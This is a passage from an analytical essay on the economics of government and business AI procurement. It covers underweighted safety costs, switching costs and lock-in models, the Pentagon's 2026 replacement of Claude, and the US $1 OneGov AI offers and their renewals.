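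Some of the uncertainty is avoidable. Johnson and colleagues heard that suppliers often shared basic information only if a city asked for it, and that some city employees did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give people false information. Employees often learned what the technology could do from sales demonstrations, which gave salespeople a lot of influence over how cities understood it.

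An uncertain cost still has an expected value. Suppose a buyer plans to use a system for four years and has two offers. The first has a purchase price of 1 million, and supervising the system is equally likely to cost 200,000 or 800,000 a year. The second has a purchase price of 2 million, and supervision costs 100,000 a year. Before discounting, the expected four-year total is 3 million for the first offer and 2.4 million for the second. But if the buyer leaves supervision out because nobody can give an exact figure, the first offer appears to cost half as much as the second.

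Better information may not fully correct buyers' preference for a low purchase price. Hausman doubted that uncertainty and the prospect of better technology could explain discount rates as high as those he found. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that buyers of Hyundai and Kia cars gave future fuel costs less than half their proper weight, even though the cars carried labels with official fuel ratings. AI buyers could likewise give too little weight to a safety-cost estimate in a purchasing file.

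### Costs that other people bear

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that private companies are likely to spend too little on security. A company bears its own losses from a breach, but the breach can also harm competitors and national security, and the company has no financial reason to pay to prevent that wider harm.

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs €3 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a serious theft from 5% to 2%. The theft would cost the company €50 million and everyone else €200 million. The safeguard would save the company an expected €1.5 million a year, half its price, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. The expected saving for the company and everyone else combined is €7.5 million a year, more than twice the safeguard's price.

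The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the shortfall is. IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for its assessment, but it did not measure the underinvestment it claims. AI companies also have strong reasons of their own to protect their models. According to IAPS, a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief could easily use a stolen copy. Anthropic, for example, moved about 150 engineers to security and related work. A company can therefore spend heavily on security in its own interest and still spend less than would be best for society.

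IAPS also acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently break into high-security government systems. Governments have a direct interest in national security, so disregard for harm to others can't explain every breach. Skilled attackers may get through even when the defender has strong reasons to keep them out.

Fear for its reputation can make a company take more of the harm from a breach into account, but only if people find out about the breach. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, according to IAPS, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. IAPS wants companies to share information about incidents with governments, partly because this could encourage the companies to improve their security.

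Public buyers can overlook harm to others too. A few of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied had made protecting residents' privacy or limiting surveillance an official priority, and one employee said this led her to ask suppliers about consent and training data. Most employees never mentioned either concern when they described how they reviewed technology. Whether a city considered these harms depended largely on its existing policies.

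### When buying cheaply makes sense

Choosing the lower price is not an error if the buyer has considered the later costs and expects to avoid them, because its project is short or because it wants a temporary system until AI prices fall.

A buyer that is short of cash is a different case. Suppose an agency has 2 million to spend this year and can't borrow. It can afford system A, at 1 million, but not system B, at 6 million. Over five years A will cost 5 million more in total, before discounting, but the agency has no better option. If anyone made a mistake, it was whoever set the budget, because providing another 5 million up front would have saved more than that later. A company that can borrow at 10% doesn't have this excuse, because A is cheaper over five years only at discount rates above about 29%.

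One can tell these cases apart by asking what would change the buyer's decision. If seeing the life-cycle cost would change it, the buyer was making an error. If only having to pay the whole cost itself would change it, the problem is how the organisation or the law divides that cost. A buyer with a short project would make the same choice either way.

The reason buyers favour a low purchase price also affects which remedy will work. Hausman suggested that the government could teach households to compare purchase prices with running costs. This would help people who had misjudged the total cost, but not those who understood it and couldn't afford the better model. For them, he suggested that electricity companies could borrow money to buy efficient appliances and lease them to customers. But he noted that efficient appliances would reduce the companies' electricity sales. An AI supplier that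 charges by the amount of text its model processes has a similar conflict of interest when it advises customers on cutting running costs.

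## How does a purchase become hard to leave?

An organisation is freest to choose an AI system just before it signs a contract. Afterwards, its staff write instructions for the system, connect it to their data and learn how it behaves, so leaving tends to get harder the more they use it, even if the supplier never raises its price.

### What ties a buyer to its supplier

Much of the work goes into writing prompts, the written instructions for a model, and building workflows, which link prompts and other automated steps into a longer task. Staff usually refine both by trial and error until one model gives good results. Another model may respond differently to the same words, so a buyer that changes supplier has to retest its prompts and rewrite some.

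Stored data also makes leaving harder for a buyer, because of the conversation histories and transfer fees already mentioned. Uploaded documents and records of past corrections may be in a format that a rival's tools can't read.

Some buyers need security certification, an official approval to run a system on a protected network. The approval covers a particular system, so these buyers cannot switch to a better or cheaper rival until it has its own approval.

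The cost of changing staff habits is harder to estimate. Staff who have learned one system work more slowly on the next, and they may like the old one better. Farrell and Klemperer count psychological attachment as a switching cost, citing research in which people came to prefer products they had already chosen or been given.

An organisation can also lose the ability to do the work itself. If AI writes most of a department's code for three years, the department may hire fewer programmers, and those who remain may get out of practice. It then can't drop its supplier until a new one's system is working, because its staff can't write the code themselves in the meantime.

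Finally, a buyer may promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount, and if it leaves early, it pays for services it doesn't use. Farrell and Klemperer separate costs written into contracts, such as the loss of a loyalty rebate, from "real" switching costs. A lost rebate moves money from buyer to supplier, while the hours staff spend rewriting prompts are a loss to society. However, Business Today reports that Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with US government bodies has no minimum.

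In this invented example, a buyer promises to spend at least €300,000 a year with a supplier for three years. Over the first two years, the buyer builds 40 workflows, each of which would take 60 hours to rebuild at €80 an hour. It also trains 500 staff, whose time costs €50 an hour. Each would lose two hours a week for ten weeks while learning a rival system.

| Cost of moving to a rival | On signing (€) | After two years (€) |
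|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding workflows | 0 | 192,000 |
| Moving stored data | 0 | 50,000 |
| Certifying the rival system | 0 | 300,000 |
| Staff time lost while learning | 0 | 500,000 |
| Hiring back lost skills | 0 | 100,000 |
| Unspent commitment | 900,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 900,000 | 1,442,000 |

Certification adds nothing to the cost of switching on the day of signing, because the buyer would have to certify either system. Two years later, the buyer's system is approved and only the rival still needs certification. The buyer's remaining spending commitment shrinks as the money is spent, but the other switching costs grow by more than that.

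If the rival would save this buyer €400,000 a year, the buyer would need about 3.6 years to recover the cost of moving. A buyer that needs the system for only three more years is therefore locked in, mostly by its own ordinary use of the system.

Some switching costs arise only once, while others recur with every move. The difference matters to a buyer that may want to return to its old system. Staff who learn a new system still know the old one, so going back requires little retraining. But the buyer would have to repeat the paperwork of closing one account and opening another.

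Government buyers had similar trouble with earlier technology. In a study cited by Farrell and Klemperer, Greenstein found that federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s were likely to buy again from their existing vendor, even after accounting for other reasons the vendor might have suited them. Greenstein suggested that switching costs gave existing vendors an important advantage.

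### A low price first, a high price later

Suppliers set their opening prices knowing that customers will find it hard to leave. Farrell and Klemperer model this with two suppliers and one buyer, who needs one unit of the product in each of two periods. Neither supplier can commit in advance to its later price. Suppose that supplying a unit costs either supplier 10 in each period and that switching would cost the buyer 4.

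A rival can't charge less than 10 without making a loss, and a buyer who moves also bears the switching cost of 4, so moving costs at least 14. The existing supplier can therefore set the later price just under 14, keep the customer and earn a profit of almost 4.

Both suppliers expect that profit when they compete for the buyer at the start, so they undercut each other until the opening price reaches 6, where the loss of 4 cancels out the later profit. In general, if supply costs c and switching costs s, the opening price is c − s and the later price is c + s.

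The buyer pays 6 and then 14, for a total of 20. If switching were free, it would pay 10 each time, for the same total. The switching cost changes when the buyer pays but not how much, and because the buyer never switches, nobody incurs that cost. An opening price below cost therefore does not prove that a supplier is trying to drive out rivals, and the one-dollar offers to US agencies could be harmless for the same reason.

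In this model, competition pushes the opening price down to 6 whether or not the buyer foresees the higher later price, so a short-sighted buyer also pays 20 in total. But an agency that expected to pay 6 again will be 8 short in the later period.

### When the opening discount is too small

Short-sightedness does cost the buyer money when suppliers have different costs. Suppose supplier A's cost stays at 10 in the later period, but supplier B's rises to 12. If the buyer starts with A, A can later charge 16, because moving to B would cost the buyer 12 plus 4 for switching. If the buyer starts with B, B can later charge only 14, because moving to A would cost 10 plus 4. B's later profit is then 2, so it would lose money overall if its first price were below 8.

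A short-sighted buyer compares only the opening prices, so A can win by charging just under 8, and the buyer pays 24 in total. A buyer that looks ahead sees that B would cost 22 in total, 8 at first and 14 later. To match that total, A has to open at 6, so looking ahead saves the buyer 2.

A low opening price can also distort how much a buyer uses. In Klemperer's example, a printer is priced below cost but needs expensive ink, so people may buy a more elaborate printer than they need and then print too little. An AI buyer might similarly connect a cheap system to every department, then ration its use when the price goes up.

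The low opening price depends on competition at the start. In the simple model, two suppliers are enough to produce an opening price of 6 and a later price of 14. If only one company's AI model is approved for a classified network, no competitor forces that company to open at 6. It could charge 10 at first and 14 later, for a total of 24 instead of 20.

Having only a few suppliers also helps explain why switching costs raise profits in most of the fuller models. Klemperer explains that a supplier that fails to win a customer today can still expect future profits, because it can attract some of its rivals' customers later. It therefore has less to lose and doesn't bid as hard. A supplier that must charge old and new customers the same price has another reason to keep that price high, since any discount for new customers also goes to customers who would have stayed anyway.

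Very high switching costs can make the necessary discount impossible. If leaving cost 12 instead of 4, the later price would be 22, and the supplier would have to pay the buyer 2 to take the product at the start. Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends. If suppliers therefore don't go below a price of zero, the buyer pays 22 in total and loses 2.

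Buyers that stay for a long time can lose as well. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model with many periods, in which each customer has a fixed chance of still needing the product in the next period. If that chance is 50%, nobody discounts the future, and supply costs 10 per period, a new customer pays 8 and an existing customer pays 12. A buyer that leaves after one period has paid 2 less than its supply cost. A buyer that stays for five periods has paid 6 more than its supply cost, so long-term customers subsidize those who leave early.

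A contract that fixes the later price would prevent the increase, but a supplier can also take advantage of a locked-in customer by cutting quality. Farrell and Klemperer note that fixing the price does little to protect the customer if the contract can't also specify quality.

Suppose a contract fixes the price at 10 in both periods. In the later period, the supplier saves 1 by monitoring its system less closely, and this raises the buyer's expected losses from incidents by 3. The buyer stays because leaving would cost 4.

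Cutting monitoring is worse than raising the price. When a supplier raises its price by 4, it gains the 4 that the buyer loses, and competition at the start can return that gain as a discount. When a supplier cuts monitoring, the buyer loses 3 but the supplier gains only 1, so competition can lower the opening price by at most 1, which leaves the buyer 2 worse off. Weaker monitoring may also harm people outside the contract, who receive no discount.

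A cut to safety work is also harder to notice than a price rise. A price rise appears on the invoice, but buyers may not learn that a supplier has reduced testing unless they run their own tests or something goes wrong.

### How easily do buyers change models?

The model shows what high switching costs would do, but not whether AI buyers face them. Some evidence suggests that changing models is easy. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of large language models through one connection. It tracks the daily use of 249 models between January and April 2025 and looks closely at three releases: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

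Developers took up all three quickly, and use levelled off or grew more slowly after a few weeks. Four popular applications, two for programming and two for chat, each used a mix of models. Companies could evidently try a new model without much trouble.

Customers were less willing to switch suppliers than to switch between one supplier's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had no obvious effect on the use of other companies' models. It also remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini was cheaper ($1.25 per million tokens, against $3) and scored higher on a programming test (72.9%, against 60.4%). Limits on the use of Gemini's trial version may explain part of the difference in popularity. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with programming tools, or qualities the test missed. Integration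 could make Claude hard to leave, but customers would also have a good reason to stay if its quality was better.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to December 2025 and added data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The leading model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point in the year. The ten leading models at the end of the period had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier.

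Individual firms changed much less than the market did. In any month, more than half used a single model. Most of the others put over 90% of their use into one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that firms were experimenting with alternatives rather than relying on several models.

These findings are compatible because a market can change quickly even if few customers switch suppliers. New customers choose the newest models, and existing customers upgrade to their supplier's latest version. In Fradkin's data, daily use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens in three months, so much of the demand was new.

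The firm-level figures may also overstate loyalty. They come from Azure, which did not yet sell Anthropic's models. A firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere would appear to use a single model.

AI buyers seem somewhat reluctant to switch models, even when they could pay less. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models, which anyone can host, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, likewise found almost no overall relationship between a model's price and how much it was used. As with cloud customers, buyers may stay because they are satisfied, because they are locked in, or both.

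Several companies may host the same open-source model at different prices. When one host raises its price by 1%, its sales of that model fall by only slightly more than 1% in the short run, according to a preliminary estimate by Demirer and colleagues. Many customers do not seem to switch hosts immediately for a small saving, even when they could keep the same model. But hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate does not fully separate the effect of price from other influences.

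OpenRouter's customers probably find switching easier than most AI buyers do, since the service exists partly to remove the technical work of switching. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and programming and role-play make up a large share of the activity. The results are most relevant to developers whose own software calls a model, and they provide little evidence about an organisation that has built a model into a certified system.

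Another reason programming tools are easier to leave is that the code they have written still runs after the buyer cancels them. If developers use AI to move that code to another programming language, they can run their existing tests to see whether it behaves as before. A workflow that calls a model, by contrast, stops when the buyer removes the model. AI can help rewrite the workflow, but on a certified network the buyer must still satisfy a security authority that the replacement is safe.

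### The Pentagon removes Claude

In 2026, the US Department of Defense had to replace Anthropic's Claude in certified systems. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The department ordered Claude's removal because of a dispute over how the military could use it, not because of its price.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition that gives Anthropic's side of the dispute. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025, it insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

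The department rejected those terms. It argued that defence software must be available for every lawful purpose (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) and that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic accuses the government of punishing the company for what it says about AI safety.

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to Reuters, and Anthropic's petition says the notices arrived on 4 March. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

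The hardest system to change appeared to be Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Maven relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a Reuters report that CNA carried on 4 March, a source said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the department and other security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion. Reuters could not find out how long the change would take.

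Later in March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors about the order. In the report, which Military Times published, one contractor said recertifying systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

Interviewees described several of the switching costs discussed earlier. Developers were going to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some work Claude used to do. One contractor complained that IT staff had only just made military users comfortable with AI. Most interviewees spoke anonymously and many preferred Claude, so they may have overstated the difficulty. Another senior official agreed that developers were frustrated but said they should not rely on a single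 tool.

A technologist at the Pentagon said that colleagues were delaying the move away from Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. Officials and contractors were also debating whether to commit to another supplier or leave Anthropic in a way that would let them return quickly. An organisation that expects to return has reason to keep its old prompts and workflows, which makes going back easier but gives it less reason to finish the move.

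On 10 September, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that Maven had changed over "months ago". He expected the rest to be done by the end of the month. He also said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both.

In response to questions from the BBC, the department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence and military operations against Iran. Some called Claude critical, and multiple sources said it was embedded in Maven.

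These accounts may be partly compatible. Claude could have remained in other systems after Palantir removed it from Maven, and Michael said that about a tenth of the work was unfinished. But if Maven still used Claude in late September, his statement was wrong. The BBC could not establish why the department missed its August deadline.

Accounts of the effects also differ. On 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the time the replacement took showed that such systems "are not just plug and play".

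### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the department's action in two courts because the government had used two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the department had violated the company's right to free speech and struck down the designation under one of those laws. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. This ruling lets the department keep excluding Claude from its systems and defence contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

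Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider. The government opposed a rehearing by the full court on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

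### The time and cost of leaving

The removal took just over seven months from Hegseth's order to the department's announcement, more than five weeks longer than planned. That is much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested for certification alone. One possible reason is that his estimate was for replacing a whole system, while the department kept Maven and changed the models inside it.

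The seven months reflect more than technical difficulty. Some staff delayed the work because they hoped for a settlement, while a large contractor, several rival suppliers and an order from the head of the department probably sped it up. A city government with a small IT team might need longer to replace a much simpler system. Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret, because it could refer to systems, users or tasks, and the remaining tenth may have included the hardest ones.

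The financial cost is unknown, though Saunders called it substantial without giving a figure. A full estimate would include Palantir's rebuilding work, certification, any period in which the department paid for both old and new models, and the time staff lost. Sankar's claim of no operational impact doesn't rule out a substantial cost, because military operations can continue while analysts work longer hours to support them. Palantir also had an interest in making the change look easy, since Sankar credits the company's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models.

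Comparisons of staff productivity are no more conclusive. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. The difference therefore doesn't measure what the department lost by giving up Claude. To measure that loss, the department would have to compare time and errors on the same tasks before and after the change.

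The case is also weak evidence that low purchase prices lock buyers in. It shows that an AI system can become difficult to remove, but nothing in these accounts suggests that a cheap opening offer made the department dependent on Claude. Michael blamed the decision to rely on one model and called that decision a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. This should make it easier to drop any one of them if staff keep their workflows usable with the others. But the department will pay more each year because it will have to certify and retest several models instead of one.

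## What happened when US agencies bought AI for a dollar?

In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each agreed to supply AI to US federal agencies for a dollar or less. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the flat fee with charges that rise with use, so the offers are an early test of whether a very low opening price leaves public buyers worse off later.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated the prices under OneGov, its programme for bargaining with software companies on behalf of the whole government. GSA announced the OpenAI agreement on 6 August. Each participating agency could pay $1 to use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for one year. OpenAI also offered training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models, which suggests that limits applied at other times.

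Anthropic's agreement followed on 12 August and covered Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies. An agency could buy up to a year of Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for a dollar, and GSA said Anthropic would provide technical support to help agencies build Claude into their work. Later that month, Google offered Gemini for Government for 47 cents.

GSA announced Anthropic's price as $1 per agency, but some news reports, including MeriTalk's and Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026), give it as $1 per user. An agency with 50,000 staff would pay $1 at the first price and $50,000 at the second. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* reports that the Federal Communications Commission paid $1 in July 2026 for an 85-day trial of Claude, which fits the price GSA announced.

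By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, and about 3.4 million people could use the tools, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). If every order cost a dollar or less, the suppliers together collected little more than $120. It is less clear how many people used the tools. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over 1 million users in federal, state and local government, but MeriTalk reported that the company said over 1 million government employees had access.

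The dollar covered only the supplier's fee, so agencies still had to pay for their own security checks, training and review. FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, now has minimal support staff, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Former employees told ProPublica that it does little more than approve suppliers' claims, although GSA says its oversight has become stronger. If the former employees are right, agencies have to do more of the checking themselves, and many lack the staff for it.

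### A rival's protest

On 15 August 2025, Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI services to the government, protested the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to GAO, which also hears companies' complaints about federal contracts. According to Bell's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals* (2025), Ask Sage claimed that a price of $1 broke the rules on reasonable pricing, since commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month. It also argued that a very low first-year price, with no clear price for later years, would weaken future competition, and that some of the services lacked the necessary security approvals. It soon filed a third protest, against the Google agreement, on much the same grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

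GAO dismissed the protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements on 18 December without considering these arguments. GSA had introduced the $1 prices by changing an existing contract with Carahsoft, a reseller of products from more than 300 companies. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GAO does not normally review changes to a contract already awarded. It makes an exception if a change goes beyond the contract's original scope, but only a company that could itself bid for the contract can object on that ground. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier with no right to protest.

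Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, said the offers would lock agencies in and waste billions of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). He had a commercial interest, since his company competes with the ones it challenged, but GAO's dismissal of the protests did not settle whether he was right.

### Tillipman's warning and GSA's answer

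Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, made the case against the offers in a March 2026 paper. According to FedScoop, she argued that a nominal price makes a deal look exciting and low-risk because the larger costs come later.

One version of this practice is buying-in, the term in US procurement rules for offering a price below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. Tillipman pointed out that the Federal Acquisition Regulation warns against it. During the cheap first contract, staff build the tool into their daily work, so leaving at renewal would disrupt months of that work. The supplier knows this, and the agency can no longer credibly threaten to leave. Tillipman concluded that agencies would lose their bargaining power before renewal and should secure their terms while they still had it.

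She expected agencies to keep the software mainly out of habit, because most people stay with a tool to avoid the trouble of switching. She did not claim that the software itself would trap them. She said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it. Taking a tool away can also create a safety problem if staff turn to personal accounts that nobody monitors. In a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals said they already used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

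The offers probably meet the first half of the definition of buying-in, since $1 cannot cover a year of computing for a busy agency. The second half, which concerns the suppliers' intent, is harder to establish. They may have expected to recover the loss from the same agencies, but they could also have wanted publicity or to win state and local customers. None of the three suppliers has published what it costs to serve the government, so outsiders cannot tell whether later prices include a charge for the first year's losses.

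GSA defends the offers as a way for agencies to learn before committing. Laura Stanton, who was running GSA's purchasing arm, said in a September 2026 press release quoted by MeriTalk that agencies had wanted to try new technology before starting a lengthy acquisition. A formal tender requires an agency to describe what it needs, which is difficult when its staff have never used the product. According to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, a NASA procurement official said the offers had helped his agency establish the value of AI, and a GSA official said some agencies had used them to negotiate their own contracts.

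The trial year also produced usage records. Agencies can use these to forecast their bills, and suppliers can use them to see which agencies rely on their products most. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he did not expect the price to stay at $1, but that suppliers would be able to justify their new prices with figures on use and cost.

Both sides can be right, because a trial can teach an agency a lot and still leave it dependent. The risk of dependence grows with the size of the trial. In *Buy SI*, its page for agency buyers, GSA recommends starting with a small group of users. (SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) But the $1 fee covered a whole agency, so adding users did not raise it, and the Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its entire workforce.

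### The renewals

The three main offers were due to end on 30 September 2026, and in August agencies still had little idea what would replace them. FedScoop found that Gemini customers would have to renew at a price per user, according to Carahsoft's page for the product. Carahsoft's ChatGPT page described prices based on the number of users, and its Claude page gave only the end date.

OpenAI instead agreed to charge agencies for the text they process (token-based pricing), at half its usual price, under a 27-month agreement that GSA announced on 10 September. The agreement has no minimum spend and waives OpenAI's standard fee of $15 per user per month. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then, on 27 October, also moved to token-based pricing, with a 40% discount and no minimum. State and local governments can use both agreements too.

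Google has kept its price at 47 cents, extending the offer first to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Two smaller suppliers also still charge nominal prices, according to GSA's page, last updated on 25 November.

| Supplier | Nominal price per agency | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
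| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | $0.42 until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | $0.25 until March 2027 |

USAi, GSA's own platform for trying out models from several companies, is also no longer free. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use. In return, GSA handles buying and testing the models, according to an official quoted in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026).

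Agencies got little notice of the new terms. GSA announced OpenAI's new terms 20 days before the old offer ended, and Anthropic's four days before. Google's second extension appeared on a GSA website two days after the first had run out. Few agencies could test and approve a replacement in that time, so an agency willing to leave would have struggled to do so unless it had prepared in advance.

### Did the prediction hold?

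Tillipman was right that the nominal price would not last at OpenAI and Anthropic. Her claim about bargaining power is harder to judge. A supplier with complete power over its customers would have little reason to give them half off, waive a fee and ask for no minimum spend. But the discounted price could still be high. Large private companies often negotiate discounts too, and without knowing what they pay, nobody can tell whether the government got a good deal.

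The table below shows what a hypothetical agency with 10,000 users could pay under OpenAI's new terms. The standard price is $15 per user per month, plus the full price of the tokens the agency uses.

| Monthly use per person, at full token price | Yearly bill under the first offer | Yearly bill under the new terms | Yearly bill at the standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $0.6 million | $3.0 million |
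| $30 | $1 | $1.8 million | $5.4 million |
| $100 | $1 | $6.0 million | $13.8 million |

The new terms are far cheaper than the standard price at every level of use, but far more expensive than a dollar. Because pricing is now based on tokens, the agency's bill also depends on how much its staff use the system. If they use it more than expected, the agency pays the extra cost, which the supplier would bear under a flat fee.

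A few heavy users can greatly increase that bill. Suppose 9,000 of the agency's staff each use $10 of tokens a month and the other 1,000 run AI agents that use $300 each. The yearly bill under the new terms would be about $2.3 million, and the 1,000 staff running agents would account for 77% of it. Wilkinson quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who gives the same warning about heavy users. According to *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase*, a FedScoop opinion article by two partners at the consultancy McKinsey, officials at all five agencies that GAO recently examined said AI costs were hard to understand.

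GSA advises agencies to set limits on use and to review their consumption regularly. This can control the bill, but it could also discourage safety checks. An agency pays for tokens each time it uses a second model to check the first one's answers or reruns its tests after an update. A manager who has to cut the bill may find those checks easier to drop than the tasks the agency bought the AI to do.

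GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use of AI to slow significantly over the next eight to ten months as introductory prices end, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. He said agencies were starting to cap how many tokens their staff could use each day, as some companies already do. If he is right, many federal users were less dependent on AI than Tillipman feared, because people who need a tool keep using it when the price rises. Even if total use falls, a smaller group of offices could still have no practical alternative and keep paying.

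Competition may explain why the renewal terms were not harsher. In the two-period model described earlier, a supplier can raise its later price by as much as it would cost the buyer to switch. Several suppliers made nominal offers at about the same time, and an agency could order ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok for $2.89 in total. An agency that ordered all four already had other tools in place when the first offers ended, so leaving any one supplier would cost it less. An agency that had built all its work around one supplier gained much less from this competition.

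### The health department keeps Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) comes closest to what Tillipman predicted. It gave Claude to its staff in December 2025, four months after the $1 offer began. In October 2026, as the offer was about to end, the department announced that it planned to buy Claude without inviting other companies to compete. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs because it required "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*.

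The HHS notice listed needs including chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, which several rival products also offer. Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. HHS later said the contract would last six months while it arranged a competition for the longer term, according to FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. Tillipman replied that the end date of the $1 offer was public, so HHS should have been ready for it.

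Other evidence suggests that HHS could leave Claude if it had to. The department disabled Claude in February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A federal judge later blocked that order. David Timm, a lawyer who handles government contract disputes, told FedScoop that the department had managed to "muddle through" without Claude, presumably with other models. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its own chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini.

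The department may therefore have been more worried about inconvenience than about being unable to work. That could still be lock-in, unless its staff simply prefer Claude. The planned competition should give a better idea of whether they do.

The contract is probably small. HHS used a simplified procedure for purchases below $350,000, although Timm was not sure it was the right procedure. At $20 per user per month, $350,000 would cover about 2,900 people for six months, far fewer than the whole workforce. If the contract stays below the limit, either few employees use Claude regularly or HHS will pay much less than the usual commercial price. Four days before the $1 offer ended, GSA announced Anthropic's 40% discount, which gave HHS another way to keep the service.

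### Microsoft's free security upgrades

An earlier giveaway produced a clearer result. In 2021, after Russian hackers had stolen data from federal agencies, the White House asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services. A ProPublica investigation found that the company also gave agencies its most advanced security features free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. The licence that included these features retailed for nearly 60% more than the one many federal employees were using, and agencies had resisted paying for the upgrade for years.

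Former salespeople told ProPublica that all the Defense Department customers who accepted the offer, including every military service, began paying for the upgrade when they renewed in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. Microsoft's staff advised them to save money by dropping rival security products, which made it harder to switch back. Two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business as a result.

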